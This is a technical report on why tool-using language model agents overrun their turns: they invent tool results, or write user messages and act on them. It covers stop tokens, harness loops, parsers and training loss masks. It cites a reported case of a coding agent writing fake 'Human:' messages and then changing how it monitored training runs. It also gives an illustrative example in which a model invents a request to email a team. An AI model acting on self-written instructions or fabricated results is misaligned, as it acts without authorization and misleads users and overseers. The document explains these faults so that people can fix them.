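# When language models do not stop for a tool: continued generation and invented tool results

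## How a model's turn ends and a tool takes over

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its knowledge ends with its training data and it cannot look anything up by itself, so developers connect it to tools such as search engines, databases, code interpreters and weather services. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. A separate program, the harness, runs the tool and adds the tool result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Developers usually call a model that works in such a loop an agent.

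The loop works only if the model stops generating after a tool call, so that the next text comes from the tool. Sometimes the model keeps writing instead, and it may invent a tool result, base an answer on an invented result, or write a message in the user's name. How this can happen depends on what the model receives as input and how its output normally ends.

### One stream of tokens

The unit that a model reads and writes is the token, a word or part of a word. Hugging Face's *What are LLMs?*, a lesson from a company that hosts open models and courses about them, gives the example of "interesting", which a model can build from "interest" and "ing". At each step the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 of them in Llama 2, an older model from Meta). Software picks one token on the basis of those scores, adds it to the end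 of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the model supplies

p(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the probability of each candidate for the next token xₜ, given every token before it. Nothing in that expression records who wrote the earlier tokens. A person's question, a database's reply and the model's own words from a moment ago all enter the calculation in the same way.

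According to a Microsoft primer for developers, software converts the system message, the conversation history and the user's new input into tokens and passes them all to the model. Markers between the parts therefore have to show each part's role, meaning whose text it is. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies and tool calls), reasoning (the working that many models write before they answer or act) and tool. The fixed format of these markers is called the chat template.

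Templates are conventions that vary between developers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows the same kind of chat formatted for Mistral-7B-Instruct and for Zephyr-7B, and the markers differ even though both models descend from the same base model. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how role labels affect whether models flag errors, had to record the markers separately for each model because of this variation. In all of these templates, most markers are special tokens, which are single vocabulary entries that software never splits. The model scores them at every step like any other token, so it can write them.

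A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of writing by one party, after which control passes to another. The model signals the end of its turn by writing a special token called a stop token. This works only because the generation software checks for the token and ends the loop when it appears, which is why Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises developers who train a chat model to declare which token closes the assistant's text. If the software does not end the loop, generation can continue, because the formula above gives probabilities for the next token after any text, including a complete answer or a complete tool call.

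### A weather lookup that works

Suppose a user asks for the weather in Mumbai. This task comes from a benchmark that Gurram (2026) ran on 13 models, using simulated tools, in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The wording and temperatures below are made up. Words in braces stand for the template's markers, and bold text is what the model wrote.

> {user} What is the weather in Mumbai? {end} {reasoning} **This needs current data, so use get_weather. {end} {assistant} get_weather(city: Mumbai) {stop}** {tool} 31°C, humid {end} {assistant} **It is 31°C and humid in Mumbai. {stop}**

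A system message, omitted here, comes first and lists a tool named get_weather, which takes a city. The user's question comes next. The template then adds a marker that opens the model's turn, and the model writes its reasoning, then the tool call, then the stop token, all before any program has looked anything up.

The software recognizes the stop token and stops running the model. The harness then extracts the call from the text, runs get_weather with "Mumbai" as the input, and receives a reading of 31°C. It adds a tool marker, the reading and a closing marker to the stream, opens a new stretch of assistant text, and runs the model again on the whole stream from the beginning. The model now predicts an answer from a context that contains the temperature, and its second stop token returns control to the user.

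*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark about tools with poor documentation, describes a tool as having a name, a description, a specification of its parameters and an executable function e. The model uses the description to produce a name and arguments. The system then computes the result r = e(arguments) without the model's involvement and appends r to the context.

Real formats follow this pattern with some variations. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a format called harmony. According to OpenAI's guide to the format, the model may write several messages without stopping, typically some reasoning and then a tool call, with an ordinary end marker between them. Two other tokens halt generation, one when the answer is complete and the other when the model has requested a tool. After a tool call, the developer should send the earlier reasoning back with the result so that the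 model can continue from it. Once the model has given a final answer, the guide recommends dropping the old reasoning. Meta's Llama 3.1 format similarly has one token for use in the middle of a multi-step exchange with tools and another for when the model has finished its response.

Developers who use a model through an API generally receive a structured response rather than raw tokens. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, each response from the company's Claude models includes a field that gives the reason generation stopped. The value "end_turn" means that the response is complete, and "tool_use" means that the developer must now run a tool. As long as the reason is "tool_use", the sample code keeps running the tools, adding the response and the results to the conversation, and calling the model again. The results go back in a message with the user role, so the separate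 tool role is only a convention.

### The same lookup with an overrun

Here is the Mumbai stream again, except that no halt follows the tool call.

> {user} What is the weather in Mumbai? {end} {reasoning} **This needs current data, so use get_weather. {end} {assistant} get_weather(city: Mumbai) {tool} 28°C, light rain {end} {assistant} It is 28°C with light rain in Mumbai. {stop}**

The model wrote the tool result, so the 28°C did not come from a weather service. The result r should be the output of the function e, but here it is a sequence of likely tokens drawn from p. The call and the format are correct, and the answer agrees with the tool result, so someone who saw the text without the bold type could not tell it from a successful lookup.

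Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, part of the same course on agents, shows a real example. The prompt describes a weather tool and asks the model to write a thought, then an action, then an "Observation:" with the action's result, repeating these steps until it reaches a final answer. When asked about London, Llama 4 Scout wrote a proper call but then made up an observation, partly cloudy and 12°C, and repeated it in a final answer. The lesson then runs the request again with the software set to stop at the word "Observation:", and the output ends at the call. The lesson runs the function, pastes in its result ("sunny with low temperatures", which the function returns for any city) and lets the model resume. The model then uses that result in its answer.

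This is a single demonstration with a toy tool, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It does isolate the cause fairly well, since the model, question and instructions stayed the same and the main change was whether generation was halted. It also shows that a small change can determine the outcome in a format like this, where the marker for a tool result is an ordinary English word and the result sits inside the assistant's own message.

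The model can also keep generating past its own turn and write the user's side of the conversation. In the next version, the lookup works correctly, but the model continues after giving its answer.

> {tool} 31°C, humid {end} {assistant} **It is 31°C and humid in Mumbai. {end} {user} Thanks. Send that to the whole team. {end} {assistant} send_email(to: team, text: 31°C and humid in Mumbai) {stop}**

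This time the temperature is real but the instruction is invented, and the stream ends in a well-formed call that a harness that doesn't check for this will carry out. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a LessWrong post, two users report something similar in Anthropic's programming agent. While monitoring training runs unsupervised, the agent produced messages headed "Human:" and then acted on them, in some cases changing how it did the monitoring. Their evidence is what the application displayed, which doesn't show whether the model ran past the end of its turn or a software fault mislabeled some text.

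### Why the model can write any part

The assistant is one role in a document, not the model itself, and the model can continue the document wherever it breaks off, including in the user's or the tool's lines. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text of every kind and then on conversations, which reach it as the same kind of token stream. Hugging Face's guide to templates warns of the reverse of the overrun, in which the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it if the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

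Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, deliberately had 11 open-weight chat models from the Qwen3.5, gpt-oss and GLM families write the user's turn. After each model answered a question, the researchers added the marker that opens a user's turn and let the same model continue. A second language model judged whether the new text was a genuine reaction to the answer. Some of it read much like a real user's message. In one test, the researchers added "What do you think?" to the end of a poem by GLM-4.7, and the model, now writing as the user, objected that it had asked for at least 350 words.

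Such replies were uncommon when the software always picked the highest-scoring token. Under that setting, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models gave no genuine follow-up on a set of grade-school math problems. They often repeated the original prompt or continued writing as the assistant under the user's label. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B, one of the mid-sized models, raised its rate of genuine follow-ups from 0 to 22 percent on the same problems. So the weights that write the assistant's side can also write the user's side, though not consistently well. The experiment could not measure how often a model opens a user turn unprompted, because the researchers supplied the marker themselves.

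The harness or a person can write the next stretch of text only if generation stops, because the tool and user markers do not themselves run a tool or bring in a user. If generation continues, the model writes that stretch itself. For example, some users of gpt-oss-120b deleted the tool-call token from the software's list of stop tokens, hoping to get several calls in one response. They report on Hugging Face that they got the calls, but that the model also seemed to hallucinate and often hit its context length limit.

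### What counts as an overrun

This report uses "overrun" as a working label for the failure in which a model keeps writing past the point where its turn should have ended, whatever the cause. The model may never have written a stop token, or the software may have ignored the one it wrote. The extra text may be true, false or harmless.

The format in use determines where a turn should end, and a model has failed to stop only if it continues past that point. A gpt-oss model that closes a reasoning message and then writes a tool call is behaving as intended. So is a Claude model that writes two calls in one response, since Anthropic allows parallel calls and expects a result for each. A tool result is genuine if software put it there after running the tool, and it can be genuine even when it appears inside the model's response. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers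 and includes their results in the response.

A model can also overrun by going directly from the call to the answer, without writing out a tool result. Gurram examined 469 runs by proprietary models in which no tool was executed, and in 462 of them the model had written a call and a final answer in a single output. The answer then stated whatever the model predicted the tool would return.

Researchers and developers often call the product of an overrun a "hallucinated tool result", but they also use that phrase and similar ones for several other failures. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for the robustness of tool-using agents, uses "tool hallucination" for a call to a tool that does not exist, and classes a tool response written by the model as "fabricated observation". *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, uses "complete hallucination" for a case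 in which Gemini 3 Flash made no tool call at all. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) deals with models that assert a value after a tool has run and returned nothing usable. In the Mumbai example, this would happen if the weather service sent back an empty field and the model reported 28°C anyway. The call, the halt and the return of control all worked, so the 28°C is invented but did not come from an overrun.

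## How software makes the model stop, and how that fails

Text generation ends when the software running the model stops sampling tokens. Normally, this happens when the model produces its stop token, which the software checks for in a list of token numbers, or as soon as the output contains a stop sequence, which is a string of ordinary text chosen by the developer. A stop sequence needs no special training and works even on a model that would otherwise keep generating. Most software also has a length limit in case neither signal appears, but this limit can cut off a tool call partway through.

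After a stop token, the harness checks the output for a tool call, as in the Mumbai lookup. After a stop sequence, the software drops the matched string and the harness makes the same check on what remains. Leaving out role markers and error handling, the whole loop looks like this:

```
text = prompt
repeat:
    output = ""
    repeat:
        token = model's next token after (text + output)
        if token is in STOP_TOKENS: leave inner loop
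        output = output + token
        if output ends with a STOP_STRING: delete it, leave inner loop
        if output has reached MAX_LENGTH: leave inner loop
    text = text + output
    if output contains a tool call: text = text + result of running it
    otherwise: show output to the user and finish
```

The inner loop usually runs in a serving program, such as the open-source vLLM or a provider's own system, while the outer loop is the harness. Different people often write the two programs, so one group may rely on a stop condition that the other never set.

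### ReAct and the word "Observation:"

Stop sequences mattered most in early formats that existed only in the prompt, because the models had no special token for a tool call. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B to alternate between Thought, Action and Observation lines, as in the London weather example. The tool was a Wikipedia interface with commands to search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. The model took the format from worked examples that the researchers wrote by hand, six for a question-answering dataset and three for a fact-checking one.

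In the paper's notation, the model chooses each action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context is

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and every o is an observation from the environment. But the model receives this context as a single text, and the worked examples in it include observations as well as actions. A model that continues the pattern faithfully will write an Observation line after its Action line.

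Here is the Mumbai lookup in this format, again with the model's own text in bold. In practice each label starts a new line.

> Question: What is the weather in Mumbai? Thought 1: **This needs current data. Action 1: get_weather[Mumbai]** Observation 1: 31°C, humid. Thought 2: **The reading answers the question. Action 2: finish[31°C and humid]**

Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published code that uses a stop sequence to keep the model from writing observations itself. In the first round of the Wikipedia tasks, the program sends the prompt followed by "Thought 1:" and sets the stop sequence to a line break plus "Observation 1:". The model writes a thought and an action, and the software ends the request if the model starts to write an observation. The program then runs the action, appends the thought, the action and the real observation to the prompt, and begins the next round. After seven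 rounds without an answer, it submits an empty one. Each response is limited to 100 tokens, so if a stop were missed, the model could invent only a short passage. For a text-based household game, the code uses a line break alone as the stop sequence, so the model writes one line per step.

Without the stop, the model can write the observation itself. One developer appears to have run into this with an agent built on LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data and tools. The agent had a tool that took a description of a user's tastes and returned one of two games at random, Final Fantasy or Call of Duty. For a user who liked racing, the log contained a proper call followed by an observation with the title "Forza Horizon", a racing game that suited the user better than either of the tool's options. The function could not have returned this result, because the title was not on its list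 and the result lacked the web address that every real result included.

LlamaIndex's published ReAct prompt tells the model that the tool will respond with a line beginning "Observation:" and that it should keep repeating the format until it has enough information, which gives the model a pattern to complete. A missing stop probably caused the invented game, but the developer did not establish whether a stop was in place.

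An invented observation also defeats the purpose of ReAct. Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from ReAct and 50 from a version of the model that reasoned without tools. Hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. They credit ReAct's access to an outside source of knowledge, which an overrun bypasses.

### Special tokens and stop reasons

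Developers have since moved the stop signal into the model's vocabulary. The documentation for *create_react_agent*, a ReAct function in the widely used agent library LangChain, now describes the function as older and not well suited to production. The usual replacement is native function calling, in which the model learns a tool format during training and the provider's interface supports that format.

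In OpenAI's harmony format, the model names the tool in the header of a message and writes the arguments in the body. The software's list of stop tokens needs to include 200012, which requests the call, and 200002, which closes a final answer. It should not include 200007, the ordinary end marker. After a call, the software returns the result in a new message whose role is the tool's name.

Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a guide to that model's prompt format, lists two stop tokens: end-of-message, which should be followed by a tool result, and end-of-turn, which ends a finished answer. A tool call ends with the end-of-message token if the system prompt contains the line "Environment: ipython" or if the model calls one of its built-in tools. Otherwise, a call to a developer's own tool ends with the end-of-turn token. A harness therefore has to stop at either token and read the text to find out whether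 a tool should run.

Claude's API returns stop reasons instead of these tokens. Besides "end_turn" and "tool_use", Anthropic lists "stop_sequence", which means the output contained one of the developer's own strings, and "max_tokens", which means the length limit cut the response short. If this happens in the middle of a tool call, the developer has to repeat the request with a higher limit.

Anthropic's service also rejects a conversation unless a result with the same identifier directly follows each tool call. This guarantees that every call has a result, but it cannot show that a tool produced the result, because the developer's program supplies the text.

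| Format | Signal after a tool call | Signal after the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Developer's stop sequence, "Observation:" | A "finish" action or a "Final Answer:" line |
| Harmony | Token 200012 | Token 200002 |
| Llama 3.1, with the "Environment" line | End-of-message token | End-of-turn token |
| Llama 3.1, own tools, without that line | End-of-turn token | End-of-turn token |
| Claude API | Stop reason "tool_use" | Stop reason "end_turn" |

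### No stop set

The simplest failure is that no one has set the software to stop the model. LangChain's ReAct function sets a stop sequence by default, and LangChain documents this as a way to prevent hallucination. In the source code, the sequence is a line break followed by "Observation". Developers can turn it off, and the documentation suggests doing so for models that do not support stop sequences and so must stop on their own.

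Other agent types in the same library did not always have this protection. In March 2024 a contributor, mackong, submitted a change titled *add stop for various non-openai agents*. It covered several constructors, including one for agents that write their calls as JSON. A developer using one of these agents before then would have had no obvious reason to suspect that the stop was missing.

### A stop token missing from the list

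A native format fails in much the same way if the serving software's list of stop tokens is incomplete. Open-weight models usually come with a settings file that lists these tokens. The file for gpt-oss-120b originally included the token for a finished answer but not the one for a finished tool call. dkundel-openai and Cuenca fixed this by adding the missing token's number, 200012. Before the fix, a serving program that relied on the file alone would have had the model generate another token after every call. hammadtime and Zloi added the same number to another model's file so that the model would work with vLLM.

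A server does not have to depend on the file. vLLM's code, for example, has a function that fetches the stop tokens for harmony. But if a server does use the faulty list, the model can write the correct token in the correct place and the log can still show a tool call running on into invented text. Software often removes special tokens before it displays the output, so someone diagnosing the overrun from the log would probably blame the model.

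The serving software can also format the prompt incorrectly. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for companies that host the models, warns that this can cause cascading problems in the model's output and will at least make its tool calls worse. A complete list of stop tokens would not fix these problems, because the model might no longer write the stop token at the right point.

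### A parser that accepts the answer first

The parser is the part of the harness that searches the model's output for a tool call or a final answer. If the model keeps writing past a tool call and its output contains both, the result depends on which one the parser looks for first. The parser in Gurram's 13-model study gave priority to a "Final Answer:" line, so when no stop sequence was set, a run could end with an answer without executing the earlier tool call or producing an error message.

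LangChain's ReAct parser looks for the action first. If it also finds a final answer in the same output, it raises an error instead of choosing between them. This is safer because someone can see the error. But the parser can also reject harmless output, because it searches for the phrase "Final Answer:" anywhere in the text, including in a thought that only mentions it.

A less obvious weakness of the same parser is that its search pattern treats everything after "Action Input:" as the input to the tool. Suppose the stop sequence is off and the model writes a call for Mumbai, invents an observation of 28°C, and runs out of tokens before it reaches a final answer. The parser finds a valid action and no final answer, so it raises no error, and the tool receives "Mumbai" with the invented observation attached. A weather service would probably reject this input, but a search engine might accept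 it and return pages that match the invented observation.

### A stop string inside the reasoning

A stop sequence matches text wherever it occurs, even where the model is only describing the format. This has become a bigger problem as models now write long reasoning before they act. *Function Calling*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, advises against ReAct and similar formats for reasoning models because the model may write the stop word in its thoughts, with unexpected effects on its tool calls. Qwen gives no figures for how often this happens.

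For example, the model might reason that it will call get_weather and that "the Observation: line will contain the temperature". Software with the stop sequence "Observation:" would cut it off mid-sentence. The model has not written a call yet, so the harness has nothing to run, and a poorly written one may show the user the unfinished reasoning as the answer.

Developers can make the stop string more specific. LangChain's default matches only at the start of a line, and Yao's code also requires the number of the current round. But a more specific string is easier to miss, because a model that writes "Result:" or gets the number wrong won't match it and will keep generating.

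Qwen recommends a different format for Qwen3, called Hermes-style, in which the model puts each call between fixed tags. According to Qwen, this template returns tool results as special user messages, and the same token ends both user and assistant messages. The software can always halt at that token, and the parser can then check for tags. An ordinary word in the reasoning cannot trigger the halt, because the software compares token numbers, not spelling.

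### A call the parser cannot read

Sometimes the model stops where it should, but the call is malformed. In the pseudocode above, such a call reaches the last line and the user receives it as an answer. Qwen warns that malformed calls occur and advises developers of production software to be ready to parse the output themselves.

If Yao's code cannot split the output into a thought and an action, it keeps the first line as the thought and asks the model again for the action alone, this time with a line break as the stop sequence. LangChain's parser can instead send the model an error message where an observation would go, for example that the "Action Input:" line is missing. This is a reasonable design because the message comes from the software and gives the model accurate information for its next attempt.

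Special tokens do not remove the problem. *HarmonyError*, a thread on vLLM's forum, describes a parser that expected token 200006, which opens a message, but found 200002, which closes a final answer. A reply in the thread attributes this kind of error to a mismatch in the chat template or in the model's output, especially after further training. OpenAI's guide to harmony includes an easily overlooked rule that developers should replace token 200002, which serves only to halt generation, with the ordinary end-of-message token when they save the answer in the conversation history.

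### Halting, discarding and constraining

Stopping generation at the tool call is the easiest remedy, but the software has to use the right signal. Stopping at the string "Observation:" doesn't work if the model goes straight from the action to a final answer, because the string never appears. A stop token that marks the end of the call avoids this problem, provided the model writes it. In the harmony format, however, stopping at that token limits the model to one call per response, so some users of gpt-oss-120b took the token back off the list of stop tokens.

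The harness can also let the model finish, delete everything after the first complete call, run the tool and continue from there. Since the probability of each token depends only on the text before it, the model then continues as if it had stopped at the call. This works whether or not the extra text contains an "Observation:" line. The harness must also delete the extra text from the saved conversation, so that the model does not later treat an invented result as a real one.

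The developer still pays for discarded tokens, and if the application displays text as it arrives, the user may already have read the invented result. It is also hard to decide where to cut when a response contains several calls. Keeping only the first discards legitimate parallel requests, such as the weather in Mumbai and the weather in Delhi, but keeping them all is risky because the second call might send an email quoting a temperature the model made up after the first. Checking that each call has a valid format does not distinguish these cases.

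According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, when an application continues a conversation after a tool call, it must return the model's latest reasoning unchanged or the request will fail. The developer therefore cannot delete a tool result that the model invented in that reasoning.

Constrained output takes a different approach and prevents the unwanted text from appearing at all. At each step, the software works out the set A of tokens that the required format permits, and removes all others from the choice. If p(x) is the model's own probability for token x, the constrained probability is

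p′(x) = p(x) / Σₐ p(a) if x is in A, and 0 if it is not,

where the sum runs over every token a in A. If the format permits only the stop token after a complete call, then A has one member at that point and the model must stop, however likely an invented observation was under p.

*Structural Tag Usage*, the documentation for XGrammar, a library that enforces such formats, shows one that allows free text, followed by an opening tag with the tool's name, arguments that must fit a schema (a formal description of the permitted fields), and a closing tag. Free text inside a tag could continue forever, so the library uses the closing tag as part of the condition for ending it. The developer specifies the format, and if it allows free text after the closing tag, the model can still invent a tool result there.

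Guidance's *The Art of Prompt Design* applies a related library to ReAct. The model selects each action, and the program executes it and inserts the observation into the prompt. Yao's code used a stop sequence to divide the work in the same way.

Constraints control the form of a call but not its content. Anthropic's strict mode prevents the model from inventing parameters that are not in the tool's schema, although it supports only some types of schema. It could require the "city" parameter to contain text, but "Delhi" would pass even if the user had asked about Mumbai. Qwen also cautions that no prompt or template guarantees that a model will follow the protocol. It considers the risk greater with complex formats that rely on the model to follow them correctly than with simple ones built on special tokens, though the simple ones require training.

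### What a forced stop cannot repair

All of these ways of stopping act at or after a tool call, so they have no effect on a model that never writes one. If the user asks for the weather in Mumbai and the model answers 28°C without calling a tool, the software treats the response as an ordinary finished turn. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide treats a tool that Claude never calls as a separate problem. It lists duplicate tool names and an overly generic schema as possible causes, and recommends checking for duplicates and adding examples of valid input.

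Software can go further and force the model to call a tool, an option mentioned in Qwen's description of the protocol. This ensures that a tool runs, but it also makes the model call one when the question doesn't need it, and the arguments can still be wrong.

Even when the model stops correctly, the tool's result may not be useful. Yao and colleagues traced 23 percent of the ReAct failures they examined to searches that returned nothing or nothing helpful. In those cases the model had stopped and the result was real, but the model then had trouble recovering.

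A model can also predict a result before it reaches the stop. In an example from Meta's guide, the user asks Llama 3.1 to write code that checks whether 7 is prime. The model writes a short program, adds a comment to the last line predicting the output "True", and then correctly ends with the end-of-message token. The prediction is right, but the model wrote it inside the call, before any software had run the code.

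## How training and context affect whether a model stops

A model can overrun even when the serving software and the harness work correctly, if it does not write its stop token. The probability that it writes the token depends on the weights it learned in training and on the conversation so far.

### Stopping as a prediction

Suppose the model has just written the call for the weather in Mumbai. It gives the stop token a probability of 0.98 and the marker that opens a tool result a probability of 0.02. (These probabilities, and the others in this part, are made up.) If the software samples in proportion to these probabilities, then 2 percent of the time the model will open a tool result instead of stopping.

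Developers can change the odds with a setting called temperature, written T. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σₐ p(a)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the two probabilities stay at 0.98 and 0.02, so the chance of a miss is 2 percent. At 0.5, they are squared to 0.98² = 0.9604 and 0.02² = 0.0004, then divided by their sum, which lowers the chance of a miss to 0.0004/0.9608, or about 0.04 percent. At 1.5, the chance is about 7 percent.

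Lowering the temperature helps only if the stop token is already the most likely next token. If the stop token has a probability of 0.4 and the alternative has 0.6, the model fails to stop 60 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 69 percent of the time at 0.5. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model fails every time. A lower temperature therefore reduces occasional slips, but it makes a model that has learned the wrong continuation fail more consistently.

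Small miss rates also add up over a long task. If an agent misses each boundary with probability 0.002, independently, it has about a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of 500 boundaries (1 − 0.998^500). A developer who tested the same agent on 100 calls would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no misses and might well conclude that it always stops.

Real misses are probably not independent. Suppose nine in ten sessions have no misses, while something in the prompt or history of the tenth gives it a miss rate of 0.02 per call. The average rate is still 0.002, but only about 10 percent of 500-call sessions contain a miss, and each of those has about ten.

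### The loss mask

Developers teach a model to stop by training it on example conversations in which each turn ends in the right place. The quantity that training reduces is called the loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training program, gives the standard loss as the sum of −log p over the tokens of an example. With a loss mask, this becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

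where mₜ is 1 if the model should learn to write token xₜ and 0 if it should not. If the next token in the example is the stop token and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, that position adds 0.51 to the loss. At 0.98 it adds only 0.02.

The formula also determines how each position changes the model. For a candidate token k at position t, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for k is mₜ(p(k) − 1) if k is the token in the example, and mₜp(k) otherwise. Training moves scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the score of the token in the example and lowers all the others. If mₜ is 0, both derivatives are 0, and the model is not trained to predict the token at that position. The token remains in the context, however, so the model can still learn to use it when predicting later tokens.

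In the Mumbai lookup, the mask can go wrong in two ways that matter for stopping:

| Part of the example | Correct mask | Stop tokens left out | Tool result left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message and question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning and tool call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop token after the call | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tool result | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop token after the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

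### When training leaves out the stop token

The best-known way to lose the stop token during training is to reuse it as the padding token, as some developers do. Training software processes several examples at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that they all have the same length. It then masks the padding so that the model doesn't learn to write it. When the stop token and the padding token have the same ID, the software also masks the real stop token at the end of each example.

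Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, which covers an older version of the same program, warns that using one token for both padding and marking the end of a text can keep a model from properly predicting where its text ends. Someone who had trained distilgpt2, a small model, described this failure in a Hugging Face forum thread titled *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*. The training texts contained end tokens and the loss fell steadily, but the trained model always wrote until it reached the length limit. Another participant traced the problem to the masking of the padding token. The falling loss did not reveal the problem because the loss calculation excluded the end token.

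Other mistakes have the same effect. Hugging Face's program can restrict the loss to the assistant's messages, but it relies on keywords in the chat template to mark where those messages begin and end. If the closing keyword comes just before the stop token, the loss excludes that token. The program also cuts off examples that exceed a maximum length, so a long conversation may lose its final stop token. A developer can also train a model to end its turn with one token while the template uses another. To avoid this with some Qwen base models, Hugging Face tells developers to set the end token to match the chat template.

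How much damage these mistakes do probably depends on the starting model. A base model has not been trained to end a chat turn, so it has no existing stopping behavior to preserve. A model that already stops reliably may continue to do so, because masking the stop token leaves that behavior mostly unchanged, although changes elsewhere in the weights can still weaken it. In formats with two stop tokens, such as harmony, the padding mistake masks only the one that is also used for padding. A model could then fail to stop after its final answers but still stop correctly for tools, or the reverse.

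The evidence for the padding fault is a known mechanism and user reports, not a controlled experiment. There is little reason to doubt the mechanism, because it follows directly from the formula. But the reports describe models that failed to end ordinary text when no tools were in use, so it is an inference that the fault also affects tool calls.

### When training leaves in the tool result

The opposite mistake, which is easy to make by accident, is to train the model on text it should never write. According to Hugging Face, its training program accepts conversations that contain tool calls and tool results. The program trains the model on every token except padding, including the tool results and the user's messages, unless a developer supplies a mask, splits each example into a prompt and a completion, or restricts the loss to the assistant's messages.

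*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that training on unmasked search results teaches a model to predict a search engine's output as if it were the model's own choice. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) masks retrieved text so that the model learns when and how to search instead of learning to generate that text. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve math problems with a code interpreter, instead masks the interpreter's output to keep the model from memorizing it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) masks database results, partly because the model might otherwise memorize the contents of particular databases.

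Whether training on tool results leads a model to invent them depends on the format. In a native format, a stop token separates the tool call from the result. If the loss covers the whole conversation, the model learns to write the stop token after the call and a result after the stop token. This doesn't teach the model to skip the stop token, and software that halts generation there prevents it from writing the result.

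The risk is greater in a text format such as ReAct, which has no stop token between the action and the observation. The first token after the action belongs to the "Observation:" label, so a loss on that label directly trains the model to continue past the action. The risk is also greater in a native format if training teaches the model to write tool results but not to stop before them. These conclusions follow from the loss, but there do not seem to be any experiments that compare how often models overrun with and without a loss mask on tool results.

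*What Broke & Why* recommends building the mask piece by piece along with the conversation and checking it with code. Its sample checks confirm that the mask has the right length, contains only zeros and ones, and is not all zeros. A mask with either fault in the table above would pass these checks, so a developer would also need to check the value at each stop token and across each tool result.

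### Masking in reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured how the mask affects model performance, mostly in reinforcement learning. There, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. The attempts contain tool results, so the developer has to decide whether to train on the tokens in those results too.

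*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model wrote a query between one pair of tags, and the software ran the search and inserted three passages between another pair. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the reference exactly. Rewards of this sort may also affect whether a reasoning model imagines a tool's answer instead of calling the tool. When the retrieved passages were masked from the training loss, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.1 percent correct over seven sets of questions, compared with 34.3 percent without the mask, and it scored higher on all seven.

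*ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains with a simulated search engine instead of a real one, found a smaller difference with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The average was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it, and two of the seven sets showed no difference. The training reward also dropped substantially without the mask. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, because the model is not supposed to generate them.

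These experiments show that masking improves the training of search agents, but not that it prevents overruns. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, the software stops the model as soon as it closes the search tag, with or without the mask. The model cannot continue into an invented passage at that point, so overruns there cannot explain the 8.8-point gap.

Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary training on examples because it makes an attempt's tokens less likely if the attempt goes badly. An unmasked passage from Wikipedia can therefore become less likely only because the model misread it. This could easily disrupt training, but it would not consistently teach the model to write its own passages.

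*SSRL* (2025) suggests that the usual reason for masking tool results, that the model did not choose those tokens, is incomplete. In that method, the model has no search engine and writes both the queries and the search results from what it already knows. Masking the results still improved performance, even though the model had generated them itself. The model also continued to write search results, which the method depends on. A correct mask avoids teaching a model to write tool results, but it does not remove an ability the model already has.

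### Models trained to predict tool output on purpose

Some developers want a model to predict what a tool will return, because they expect an agent that can predict a command's result to choose better commands. A model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action is called a world model.

*CWM* (2025), from a team at Meta, introduced Code World Model, an open-weights model with 32 billion parameters. Between its general training and its final tuning, the team trained it on a large number of recorded interactions with a Python interpreter and with Docker, software that gives an agent an isolated computer to work on. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives an example of the task, in which a program defines f(x) as x + 1 and calls f(3). Given each line as it runs, the model has to predict the text that a real interpreter would supply, first x = 3, then y = 4, and finally the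 returned value of 4.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, did something similar during reinforcement learning. Their agents typed commands into a computer terminal and read the output. The standard method trains only on the commands and the reasoning, and the researchers added a second term to the loss:

L = L_RL + λL_env

Here L_RL is the usual loss, L_env is the average of −log p over the terminal's output, and λ is the weight on L_env. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, adding L_env raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 2.70 to 5.17 percent and that of Qwen3-14B from 5.17 to 10.79 percent. A third model, which had already learned from expert demonstrations, barely improved, from 7.64 to 7.87 percent.

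The models also became much better at predicting terminal output. On tasks like those used in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss per token of output fell from 0.29 to 0.07. This means the probability it assigned to a typical correct token rose from roughly 75 to 93 percent.

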